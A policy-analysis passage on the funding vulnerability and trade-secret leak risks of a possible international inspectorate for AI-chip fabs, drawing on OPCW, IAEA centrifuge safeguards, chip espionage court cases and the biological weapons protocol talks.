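In November 2026 the OPCW ran short of money. Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of the year's €83 million budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The work at risk included the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

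RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026), a Russian state agency's report on the OPCW head's speech to member states on 23 November, puts the unpaid dues at about €20 million. She said she had already told every part of the Secretariat to stop operations from 1 December so that it could assess the situation and revise its plans for 2027. She also warned that operations might have to stop from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The pause presumably covers industry inspections. If the 210 planned for 2026 were spread evenly over the year, losing December would mean 17 or 18 fewer inspections. The goal of 241 in 2027 now looks optimistic.

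The United States pays the largest share of the budget, about 22 percent of the €80 million that members owe, or €17.6 million. By mid-October it had paid only about 20 percent of its 2026 dues, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), which cites *The Washington Post*. If it had paid nothing more by late November, it still owed about €14 million, some 70 percent of the shortfall.

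In November 2025, 32 member states were already behind on their payments. Late payments that year had forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its working capital fund, the reserve that covers gaps in its cash flow. The fund's target size is €8 million to €9 million, less than half of what was missing a year later, so it can cover a few slow payers but not the largest contributor.

An inspectorate for AI chips would be even more exposed to late payment than the OPCW. The country most likely to pay the largest share would also be home to the leading chip designers, and by paying late it could weaken the inspections without breaking any rule on access. Members could reduce this risk by paying a year in advance or by building a reserve that could cover the largest annual contribution. For the OPCW, that reserve would have been about €18 million.

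A small levy on each declared wafer could instead spread the cost over the firms that make the chips, although a government could still stop its own firms from paying. Any funding method would have to be reliable, because a fab keeps running when inspections stop. If they stopped for a month and nobody had sealed the records or left cameras in place, inspectors might have to reconstruct that month's wafer starts from the firm's own accounts.

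## Known leaks from inspections and from chip makers

Nobody has publicly shown that a chemical firm lost a trade secret through an OPCW inspection. Chipmakers have repeatedly lost process secrets, mostly through their own employees. This suggests that inspectors would add little to a fab's existing risk of leaks, although leaks through inspectors may be harder to detect. A firm can often find out which files an employee copied but might never notice that an inspector had remembered a number. A government could also recruit an inspector, much as companies have recruited engineers.

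### Breaches the OPCW has reported

In its annual report on 2023, the OPCW (2024) reported that its security office had investigated and confirmed 26 breaches of confidentiality. Member states caused 25 of them through errors in handling confidential information, none of which had a high impact. The report does not describe the other breach or break the 25 down by type of information, so some of the 25 may have involved company data. Sending a firm's declaration through ordinary email, for instance, would presumably count as such an error.

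The number was higher than the year before, but it is hard to tell whether there is a trend. The OPCW's (2021) annual report on 2020 mentions investigations into potential breaches but gives no figure.

Governments were the main source of known confidentiality breaches in 2023. A chip agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would send each fab's declaration through a government office, where an official could accidentally leak a yield figure before any inspector had visited the plant.

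The chemical industry has regular opportunities to complain about leaks from inspections, because its international associations meet the OPCW Secretariat in a coordination group. According to the OPCW's annual reports, the group discussed more efficient inspections in 2020, and industry trends and changes to the inspection system in 2023. The reports do not mention leaks among the topics. This is weak evidence that inspections have not caused serious leaks, since the OPCW wrote the summaries and a firm that had lost a secret might not want its customers to know.

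The Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes over leaks, provides little more information about them. Chemical Warfare Victims Day's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, a repost of an OPCW text from October 2025, describes the Commission's role but mentions no dispute it has heard. Firms cannot bring cases there themselves, so leaks could have occurred even if the Commission has never heard a case.

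The same text lists the members serving until April 2027, who include nationals of China, Russia, Japan and the Netherlands but nobody from the United States or South Korea. Countries with leading chipmakers would probably insist on having a national on any similar body for fabs.

### The Douma documents

The best-documented leak came from inside the OPCW and concerned an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, where dozens of people died in April 2018. In March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May 2019, a website published a leaked internal engineering assessment, according to which two gas cylinders found in Douma had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air.

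The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes much of how the assessment leaked. The assessment's author, whom the report calls Inspector A, had played a minor supporting role in the mission. In July 2018 he contacted outside companies about an engineering study, and the team leader told him to stop. He then approached university professors and told them that the OPCW was officially engaging them.

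Inspector A gave the professors a USB drive that he said held only public material. A forensic analysis of the drive found documents and images from the OPCW's highest confidentiality class. He also used a personal Gmail account to send the professors drafts, and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but continued to discuss highly classified information about Douma with its staff.

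The investigation report mentions no business information, but the rules that failed to prevent this leak also protect companies' secrets. Both men had signed secrecy agreements. Limiting access to people who needed it did not prevent the leak either, because one person with access could pass the material on.

The OPCW responded by requiring all staff to complete training and acknowledge the rules in a yearly statement. It also began comparing its procedures with those of six other international organisations. Training should reduce careless mistakes, but the OPCW had judged these breaches "deliberate and premeditated".

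The investigators interviewed 29 people and examined email records but never established who had sent the assessment to the website. Neither inspector cooperated. The investigators had a published document with a known author to work from, but there might be no such document if an inspector secretly sold a fab's yield to a competitor.

#### A censure that did not hold

The OPCW censured both men in 2020. Inspector B appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a commentator's article, reports that the judges found the OPCW had not followed due process. They awarded Inspector B €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought. According to Maté's *‘Highly Protected’* (2026), the tribunal also told the OPCW to withdraw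 its decision against him.

Maté regards the inspector as a whistleblower who objected when the OPCW left out the opinion of German military toxicologists that chlorine did not explain the deaths. Al-Bab replies that the tribunal ruled only on disciplinary procedure, and that a later OPCW investigation blamed a Syrian air force helicopter for the attack in Douma. The ruling supports the complaint about procedure but does not show that the inspector was right about what happened in Douma.

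Chip inspectors could have similar disagreements. Suppose an inspector believed that 500 missing wafers were evidence of cheating, but a superior decided that they were scrap. If the inspector thought the superior was suppressing the finding, he might publish the fab's accounts to prove it, which could do as much commercial damage as a spy would. A chip inspectorate would need to let inspectors take such objections to reviewers already cleared to see the figures.

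### Attacks on the headquarters

An outsider can also try to steal the information after inspectors have taken it back to headquarters. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence disrupted an operation against the OPCW by Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that four agents had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports. They tried to get into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked outside the hotel next to its headquarters.

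A Dutch official said the agents had not breached the OPCW's security. At the time, the OPCW was examining samples from the poisoning of former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, so the agents were probably more interested in that case than in chemical companies. The OPCW (2018) said it had seen more cyber activity since the beginning of the year, but it did not report any loss of business information.

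The day after the Dutch stopped the operation, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report produced for the Skripal investigation. He said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating drug, and suggested that this was the real poison. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample used to test whether the laboratory was working properly. It is unclear how Russia obtained the report.

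This leak did not involve business information either, but it helps explain why most known leaks are political. A government that wants to discredit an investigation has to make the stolen document public. A chipmaker that obtained a rival's yield data would use it secretly, so the absence of known commercial leaks does not show that none have occurred.

The attacks have continued. In 2023 the OPCW detected more than 3,600 hacking attempts on its accounts and more than 4,500 phishing emails. In March 2026 it said it had blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails since October 2025, along with one advanced malware campaign of a kind that could take control of its systems or gain access to confidential information. Neither report mentions the theft of any company's data.

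These totals measure different things, so they do not show that attacks have nearly quadrupled. Both also count only what the OPCW caught, which would exclude a skilled intruder who copied files without disturbing anything.

Physical security has been a problem too. A violent group broke into the OPCW's headquarters on 3 December 2021. The OPCW's accounts of the break-in do not mention stolen files. More than four years later, the OPCW was still preparing a €6 million project that includes improvements to its gates, fence and intrusion detection. Construction was due to start at the end of 2026.

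A successful attack on headquarters could be much worse than a leak from one inspection, because an intruder might copy the files on every plant at once. This strengthens the case for keeping each fab's detailed wafer accounts at the fab. Headquarters would still need shipment records, and even these would be worth stealing, because they would show how many wafers each fab sent to each packaging plant.

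### What the absence of known leaks can prove

If none of the OPCW's 4,891 industry inspections led to a known leak of a firm's secrets, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.06 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about one leak in 1,600 inspections, since (1 − 0.0006)⁴⁸⁹¹ ≈ 0.05. The rate of detected diversions has the same upper limit. If the undescribed breach from 2023 came from an industry inspection, the limit on the leak rate would rise to about 0.1 percent.

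But this limit covers only leaks that somebody notices and makes public. A chemical firm might see a competitor improve its process and never suspect that the information leaked from an inspection three years earlier. If only one leak in 20 became public, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, or about 60 leaks since 1997.

Most of the inspections are also a poor guide to fabs, because a one-day OCPF visit gives inspectors little chance to learn much of value. Schedule 2 inspections are a closer match, but they made up only about a quarter of the total in 2025. If their share had been the same since 1997, there would have been about 1,200 of them, and the upper limit based on them alone would be 0.25 percent. If only one leak in 20 became known, the limit would be 5 percent.

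Inspecting 50 fabs and packaging plants every year would mean 500 visits in a decade. If 0.25 percent of visits led to a leak, we would expect one or two leaks in that time. At 5 percent, we would expect 25. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero, but chipmakers can't determine from the chemical record which end of the range to plan for.

People may also try harder to steal a fab's secrets than a pesticide maker's. Few governments cared how a particular chemical plant made its dyes, but several now treat advanced chipmaking as a matter of national security. The leak rate from chemical inspections may therefore not hold for fab inspections.

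### How chip secrets have escaped

Court cases are the best public evidence of how secrets leave a fab, although they cover only detected thefts that prosecutors thought they could prove. The cases below involve TSMC, the South Korean memory makers and Micron.

#### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Chen Li-ming worked as an engineer at TSMC before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. According to the indictment, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026), he repeatedly asked people at TSMC for trade secrets between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the material to improve its etching machines and win an order for TSMC's latest process, which is 2-nanometre. According to a report carried by WOKV, an American broadcaster, Chen photographed and copied the material.

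TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them internally and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under the National Security Act and other laws. Three other former TSMC employees received between two and six years, and a former Tokyo Electron employee received a ten-month suspended sentence, according to The Standard.

The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), Monica Chen reported in *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*. The company maintained that no confidential data had leaked.

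Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment rather than processors, wanted to know how its machines performed in TSMC's process so that it could sell more of them. A fab therefore has to worry about equipment suppliers as well as rival chipmakers, and inspectors would see many machines from competing suppliers side by side.

#### South Korean memory technology

Several prosecutions in South Korea have involved engineers who took memory technology to Chinese companies. In February 2025 a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in a case over Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. He had joined CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker.

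In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of a more advanced Samsung process to CXMT. Before leaving Samsung, prosecutors said, one researcher had copied several hundred production steps into a notebook by hand, which would not trigger an alarm on a computer network.

A Chinese employee of SK Hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, printed thousands of pages of technical documents before she left for Huawei in 2022. In 2025 an appeal court raised her sentence from 18 months to five years.

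Inspectors could easily carry secrets out in their notes. To prevent this, the French trial inspection of 1989 made inspectors leave numbered notebooks at the plant every evening. This rule would protect a recipe fairly well, because nobody could reliably memorise hundreds of production steps during a short visit. It would not protect a yield figure, because an inspector could remember its two or three digits.

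#### Micron's DRAM designs

According to the US Department of Justice's 2018 indictment in the Micron case, the president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary left in 2015 for UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. He arranged for UMC to develop DRAM technology with money from Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, and recruited former colleagues. Before leaving Micron, one of them downloaded more than 900 confidential company files and stored them on external drives and in a personal cloud account.

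UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron settled its dispute with the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua in 2023, and an American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. The acquittal shows how hard it can be to prove that a company knew it was receiving stolen material, even when the intermediary has admitted theft.

### Insiders, suppliers and visitors

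In all these cases the material came from people who worked for the chipmaker. They had months or years of access to its files and knew which ones mattered. Most then had new employers who could use the information. In the TSMC case, the supplier's employee got the material through his former colleagues inside TSMC.

None of the cases began with a visitor. This supports the view that inspectors would be a minor risk, but the cases probably understate what visitors take, because firms record which files their employees open, download and print but have no similar record of what a visitor read on a screen. Monsanto knew what the engineer who played a spy at its plant had learned, but only because he worked for the company.

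The number of people involved is a better argument for the view. If 2,000 employees at a fab knew something worth stealing and one in 1,000 of them leaked it each year, the fab would have two leaks a year. Ten inspectors who were as likely to leak would add 0.01 leaks a year, or one a century. They would double the fab's risk only if each were 200 times as likely to leak as an employee.

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion wouldn't change much with different ones, at least for ordinary theft, in which somebody sells a secret or takes it to a new job. There would be few inspectors, and they would spend days in the fab, while employees spend years. Even if inspectors were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, they would add only 5 percent to the total.

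#### What changes if a state recruits an inspector

The calculation assumes that inspectors and employees become leakers in roughly the same way, but a government looking for chip secrets would deliberately try to recruit or place an inspector. If one of the ten inspectors worked for an intelligence service and reported something valuable every year, the fab would have three leaks a year instead of two. That inspector might also visit several rival companies, which few engineers could do.

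Russia belonged to the OPCW in 2018, when the GRU sent a team to break into the organization's network. A government willing to do that would presumably be willing to recruit an inspector, although there is no public evidence that Russia did so.

However, a government has easier ways to get chip secrets than recruiting an inspector. CXMT and Huawei, for example, hired Korean engineers. An engineer can bring complete recipes and help make them work in a new fab, whereas an inspector under managed access would learn mainly about quantities, layout and yield. Recruiting an inspector is also politically risky, because if the spy were caught, the government could be accused of wrecking an agreement that it wanted its rivals to obey.

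But recruiting chip makers' employees, the easier route, is becoming more dangerous. After Taiwan's ten-year sentence, a TSMC engineer might ask for much more money or refuse altogether. Inspectors would then become more attractive recruits by comparison, especially if they were immune from prosecution, as OPCW inspectors normally are. They would also have a legitimate reason to ask detailed questions.

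An inspector could help an intelligence service without stealing anything, by learning which engineers understand a process and perhaps which ones are unhappy at work. Chen Li-ming was valuable in the TSMC case largely because of the people he knew. Escorts can prevent private conversations on site, but they cannot stop an inspector from passing on the names of engineers for a recruiter to contact later.

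I would therefore put the case for inspectors adding little risk as moderately strong for commercial theft and weak for state espionage.

 

Background checks would help less than they do inside a company, because the government that vets an inspector may also be the one that recruits them to spy. It would be safer to send teams of mixed nationality, divide the accounts among their members and let only one or two people see the yield of any fab. If that figure leaked, there would be few suspects. The fab could also mark each printed copy differently, so that a leaked page could be traced to the person who had held it.

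Punishment is harder to arrange. An agreement could withdraw inspectors' immunity in advance for theft of commercial secrets, so that an inspector would face the same prison sentence as an engineer. But a host government could then threaten an inspector with a false charge of theft just after he found that wafers were missing. An independent panel could decide whether the evidence justified a prosecution, as long as the inspector could leave the country in the meantime.

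## Secretive plants that outsiders enter, and one industry that refused

Chipmakers already let security auditors, customers and suppliers' engineers into their fabs, and they report some production data to governments. Nobody has yet asked them to accept international inspectors, but two other secretive industries have been asked. Companies that enrich uranium agreed to a compromise in the early 1980s. American drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants in the 1990s, and in 2001 the US government rejected the agreement that would have required such visits.

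### Outsiders who already enter fabs

#### Auditors of smart-card chips

The chips in bank cards and passports hold secret keys, so a thief could profit from stolen wafers, design files or even rejected chips. Buyers therefore often insist on chips certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. Certification covers both the chip and the places where firms design, make and test it. Evaluators from a licensed private laboratory visit the fab, and a government agency, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews their work and issues the certificate. A German site certificate lasts two years.

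The evaluators look at locks, alarms and computer networks, and at how staff store masks and ship wafers. Many certified sites follow a rule called zero balance. Staff must account for every security chip as it passes from one stage to the next, including failed chips, which the site must destroy. An inspector looking for missing AI chips would need almost the same records, and fabs already keep them without handing their recipes to the evaluators.

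However, the evaluators are looking for thieves, and management shares their aim. A fab that was hiding AI chips from an international inspectorate would be falsifying its accounts, which certification is not designed to catch. The fab also chooses to be certified because it wants the orders. And smart-card chips mostly come from older production lines, whose secrets are worth much less than those of TSMC's newest process.

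#### Trusted foundries

The US Department of Defense worries that someone could tamper with the chips in its weapons or copy their designs. One of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, therefore accredits "trusted" suppliers, including foundries. A foundry that wants to handle classified designs needs security clearances for the site and the staff involved. It also has to show who had custody of the chips at every stage.

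IBM was the programme's first foundry. GlobalFoundries, whose main owner is an Abu Dhabi state fund, took over IBM's fabs in 2015. The company could continue the trusted work only under arrangements that kept the fund away from it.

This access is deep, but it is a government's access to plants on its own territory, and much of its purpose is to keep foreigners out. An international team would probably not get into the same rooms on the same terms. A chip agreement would need rules for fabs that make classified chips and AI accelerators in the same building.

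#### Customers

Chip designers and carmakers regularly audit the fabs that supply them. They look at maintenance records, quality controls and how the fab handles defective batches. TSMC also has an online service where customers can track their own wafers and see test results.

Customers often also know the yield, the figure that a fab would least like to give an inspector. Foundries usually sell whole wafers, and the customer learns how many chips work by testing them. Nvidia, for example, presumably knows the yield of its own processors at TSMC.

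One yield figure can reveal others. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 65 percent, *D* is about 0.054 per square centimetre, and a phone processor of 1 square centimetre on the same process should have a yield of about 95 percent. Real fabs use more complicated models, but an inspector who learned the yield of a single product could still estimate how well the whole process was running.

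A customer can do the same calculation. The foundry tolerates this because the customer has signed a contract, wants the foundry to succeed and would have trouble finding another foundry. The foundry has none of these assurances about an inspector.

#### Resident engineers

Lithography and etching machines need constant attention, so the companies that sell them keep engineers at or near their customers' fabs. Some work inside the fab almost every day. In October 2022, when the United States restricted American help for advanced Chinese fabs, equipment makers such as Lam Research and KLA pulled out staff working at YMTC, a Chinese memory maker.

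These engineers see far more of a fab than an inspector would in a yearly visit. Chipmakers limit the risk by restricting the engineers to their own company's machines and by making their employers sign secrecy contracts. The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets for Tokyo Electron showed that these contracts do not always work. Chipmakers still let suppliers in because the machines would stop without them.

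Fabs can clearly admit outsiders without losing all their secrets. But these visitors all bring something the fab's owner wants, and the owner can usually have a person it distrusts replaced. Inspectors would bring no orders or repairs, and the owner could not turn them away.

### What chipmakers tell governments

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain for data by 8 November. It asked each chipmaker for its products and the processes used to make them, its production times, inventory and backlog, and each product's three largest customers and their shares of sales. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had ways to compel companies that did not answer.

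The request caused particular alarm in South Korea and Taiwan, where firms feared it would expose their customers' secrets. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix replied by the deadline. Although companies could mark part of their answer as confidential, TSMC said it had disclosed no customer-specific data, and the Korean firms also withheld customer details.

The department received more than 150 responses, and nobody visited the fabs to check them. Its summary, published in January 2022, reported that buyers' median stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021, and that fabs were running at more than 90 percent of capacity. The department could describe the shortage without customers' names. It would be harder to verify an agreement on AI chips without those names, because inspectors would have to follow chips from the fab to whoever received them.

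Subsidies gave the department more leverage. In March 2023 it told companies applying for money under the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises domestic fabs, to submit detailed financial forecasts. Its model spreadsheet included wafer capacity, how fully the plant would run, expected yields and prices. Korean firms complained that these were trade secrets. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC applied anyway and won awards in 2024, so they presumably supplied at least some of the figures. But giving forecasts for new American plants to a government that is paying for part of them is very different from giving actual yields in Taiwan to a body that includes China.

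#### Reports required by export rules

Export controls can compel a foundry to report even when it has no interest in doing so. In 2024 analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI accelerator, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The processor matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied dealing with Huawei. TSMC's records could have been accurate for every wafer it made and still have shown the wrong final customer.

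In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a rule for foundries. The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for an approved packaging company to confirm to the foundry that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Another is for the designer to belong to a category that the Bureau trusts. If the Bureau trusts a designer provisionally because of where it is based, the foundry must send the Bureau a report of its sales that includes a form about the customer.

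The transistor count is useful to inspectors because it separates large AI processors from most phone chips without revealing what the circuits do. The rule also requires a statement from a second company, the packager, which the Bureau can compare with the foundry's. But the rule leaves most of the checking to the firms themselves. It also serves one country's export policy, and a foundry complies because it depends on American technology. China would hardly accept reports to Washington as proof that American chip designers were keeping to a limit.

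### Centrifuge plants and the inspectors at the door

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb normally needs about 90. A centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, in thousands of fast rotors. Pipes connect the rotors into groups called cascades, which stand in large halls. A plant built for reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so the IAEA's nuclear inspectors have to know what it produces.

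The design of the rotors is a commercial secret, and also a military one because a government that learned it could build its own plant. A leak from an inspection could therefore help spread the weapons that the inspections are meant to prevent. Chip inspections would carry a similar risk if a state used stolen process secrets to build fabs outside the agreement.

The conflict peaked at Almelo, a Dutch plant owned by Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory, former senior IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that the plant refused inspectors' request to enter the halls. They could work outside, but he says that from there they could not rule out that someone was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

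The answer came from the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from 1980 to 1983. Its six parties were the United States, Japan, Australia, the three Urenco countries (counted as one), the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. They agreed on a procedure called limited-frequency unannounced access.

#### What inspectors may see

Inspectors at the plant may ask to enter the cascade halls without notice, and the operator must let them in within two hours. The model called for roughly four to twelve such visits a year, depending on the size of the plant. Two hours gives the operator time to cover a machine or put away a drawing, but is much too short to rebuild a cascade's pipework.

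The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) describes how inspectors check that nobody has rearranged the declared pipes, added valves, or installed extra points where uranium could enter or leave. They may also take measurements through the pipe walls and, in some cases, collect samples. They can do all of this without seeing inside a centrifuge.

Plants can set fixed inspection routes that show inspectors the pipes but hide the sensitive technology. The IAEA prefers such routes to curtains and covers, which it accepts only where limiting access would not protect the secret well enough. Design documents that inspectors may need again can stay at the plant, in a store that both the state and the IAEA have sealed. A state can also ask the IAEA to treat a sensitive step as a closed box and measure only what goes in and out.

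Inspectors and the countries they inspect have disagreed over how much a plant may hide. In 2004 Brazil put up panels around the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende and refused to let inspectors look behind them. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed to let inspectors see more of the pipes and connections while the centrifuges stayed hidden.

#### How to measure output without seeing the machine

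The secrecy of the rotor matters less because uranium, unlike a chip design, obeys a conservation law. What enters the plant as feed (*F*) must leave as enriched product (*P*) or as depleted waste, which engineers call tails (*T*), apart from small amounts that remain in the equipment. The same is true of the uranium-235:

*F* = *P* + *T*

*F x*_F = *P x*_P + *T x*_T

where each *x* is the share of uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.711 percent, makes product at 4 percent and leaves tails at 0.25 percent. It should then have 12.3 tonnes of product and 87.7 tonnes of tails. If the inspectors find only 11 tonnes of product, they know that something is wrong, although they have no idea how fast the rotors spin.

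IAEA inspectors check a plant's figures by weighing cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and analysing some of the contents. The most accurate scales usually belong to the operator, so the inspectors test them with sealed check weights. The IAEA wants every shipment in or out to be available for checking and aims to verify at least 20 percent of the flow, chosen at random. If each cylinder had a 20 percent chance of selection, inspectors would probably miss a single falsified cylinder but would have an 89 percent chance of checking at least one of ten.

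At some plants, the operator also records each movement of uranium in an electronic "mailbox" soon after it happens, and cannot change the entry later. The operator then keeps the uranium cylinder in an agreed place for a set time so that inspectors can check it if they come. This prevents the operator from changing the records after learning of a visit. The IAEA notes that combining short-notice visits with a mailbox can achieve the same level of checking with fewer inspection days.

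A fab could use a mailbox almost unchanged. The fab would record when each batch of wafers started, the product and the number of wafers, and inspectors would later compare the entries with what was on the line. The two conservation equations carry over less well. Wafers do not disappear, but inspectors could not use a known law to calculate what share of the chips should work. An agreement could reduce this problem by limiting wafers or total chip area instead of working chips, though this would penalise fabs with low yields.

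Enrichment inspectors can also calculate how much separation work the declared amounts of uranium required and compare it with the plant's capacity. A large gap means that part of the plant stood idle or was used for something else. A fab's equivalent capacity would be the number of wafers its slowest group of machines can process. That number might be easier to estimate than the yield, but it could still interest a competitor.

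#### Why the timing might favour fab inspectors

Unannounced visits work only if cheating lasts long enough for somebody to arrive in the middle of it. The IAEA acknowledges that some plants could turn low-enriched uranium into weapons material faster than the designers of the Hexapartite model had assumed. If inspectors came at random an average of *m* times a year, and the cheating took *t* years, the chance of at least one visit during that time would be

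*p* = 1 − e^(−*mt*)

For an operation that takes ten days, *p* is about 28 percent with 12 visits a year and about 10 percent with four.

A wafer spends months in a fab, which gives fab inspectors an advantage that inspectors in cascade halls do not have. If a batch of undeclared AI chips took three months to make, 12 random visits a year would give a 95 percent chance that an inspector was in the building while the wafers were there, and four visits would give a 63 percent chance. The inspector would still have to recognise the undeclared wafers among thousands of others in closed carriers.

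Fab inspectors also couldn't rely on environmental sampling, which the IAEA has used at enrichment plants since 1996. Its inspectors typically wipe surfaces with a cloth, and tiny particles on the cloth can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even if the material itself is gone. AI chips leave no such particles, so the nearest equivalent would be the data stored in the machines, which an operator could alter.

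#### What the arrangement has achieved

The compromise has lasted four decades, and the IAEA has improved it without giving inspectors the rotor design. There is no publicly known case of an IAEA inspector passing centrifuge secrets to a competitor or a foreign weapons programme. The best-known thief, A.Q. Khan, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where he later led the enrichment programme. The known thefts in chipmaking also involved employees and suppliers.

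Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the wider nuclear record and found no known major failure of the IAEA's strongest inspection rules. But there were few known attempts to cheat under those rules, and an older, weaker version that focused on declared plants had repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

Baker argues that concerns about secrecy in AI agreements could become as manageable as they were in the nuclear case, if researchers first develop inspection methods that protect private data. He was writing mainly about chips in data centres, and fabs are harder in one respect, because inspecting them may reveal how the chips are made.

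### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but includes no means of checking compliance. In 1995, after a feasibility study, member states began negotiating an additional agreement, or protocol, to add one. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists three main elements of the protocol: states would declare plants and laboratories that could be misused for weapons, international teams would make routine visits to them, and a state could request a short-notice investigation if it suspected a violation.

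The industry objected mainly to the routine visits. In its 1998 position, PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, warned of lost trade secrets, damaged reputations and extra regulatory costs that would make medicines more expensive. The arms-control researcher Amy Smithson summarizes that position in BWPP's *Do we need verification for the BWC* (2011), an online debate held by a network of civil-society groups.

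The worry about reputations had little to do with espionage. A headline about weapons inspectors at a vaccine factory could frighten customers even if the inspectors found nothing. A chipmaker would suffer less from one, since counting wafers at a fab would not make customers afraid to use their phones.

#### Why a microbe is harder to protect than a recipe

Many drugs and vaccines come from living cells or microbes that a company has spent years improving. A thief who stole a few could grow more, and would then have a large part of the production process. According to a 1999 American bill, the loss of a single strain of bacteria during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

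This made sampling much more dangerous than at a chemical plant, where inspectors can set an instrument to look only for listed chemicals. A fab is more like a chemical plant in this respect. A rival could learn a good deal from a stolen wafer, but the wafer cannot reproduce, and the rival can already buy finished chips and take them apart.

A visit that the State Department handled badly also made drug companies more suspicious of international inspections. In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, under an agreement by which Russia, Britain and the United States opened some of their biological sites to each other. A first fab inspection that went wrong could make chip companies similarly suspicious.

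#### Where industry and its critics agreed

The industry did accept some measures. In the joint paper *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), members of PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They also agreed that every visit should be subject to managed access, under which a plant may hide secrets if it answers the inspectors' questions in another way. But the Federation's members, whose group favoured a strong protocol, regarded routine visits as essential, while the industry thought their value did not justify the risk.

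The paper proposed adding several protections to American law. The manager of a private plant, not the government, would decide what inspectors could see there. Companies would approve declarations about their facilities before the government submitted them. They could also comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone on site would sign a secrecy agreement.

Chipmakers would probably ask for the same things. Letting the site's manager decide on access is a sensible way to protect secrets, because the manager knows best what is secret, but it is less sensible if the manager is hiding the chips. If the manager refused access, the government would still be responsible under the treaty, even though it had not made that decision.

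The two sides also expected that investigations could begin only if the protocol's executive council voted to approve them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule for challenge inspections of chemical plants, which go ahead unless its own council votes to stop them.

#### The trial visits

Several governments tested routine visits during the talks. Austria (1998) reported on a two-day international trial in August 1998. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden held a trial at a biopharmaceutical plant (*Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility*, 1998). Iran's *Report of a national trial visit* (1999) covers a visit to a vaccine and serum plant, and Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) covers one to another vaccine plant.

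In *Allergic Reaction* (2001), Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits by countries other than the United States, half of them with foreign participants or observers. All 12 reports concluded that visits would increase confidence in the convention and that companies could protect their secrets. Rosenberg led the scientists' working group on the protocol and was one of its strongest supporters, but the count is easy to check against the official papers.

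American trials in 1995 and 1996 found that the loss of secret information was a problem, while British trials found that managed access could offset it, according to a contribution to the BWPP debate by VERTIC, a London research centre on verification. VERTIC called the evidence unsatisfactory because nobody had held a large, open exercise to settle the question.

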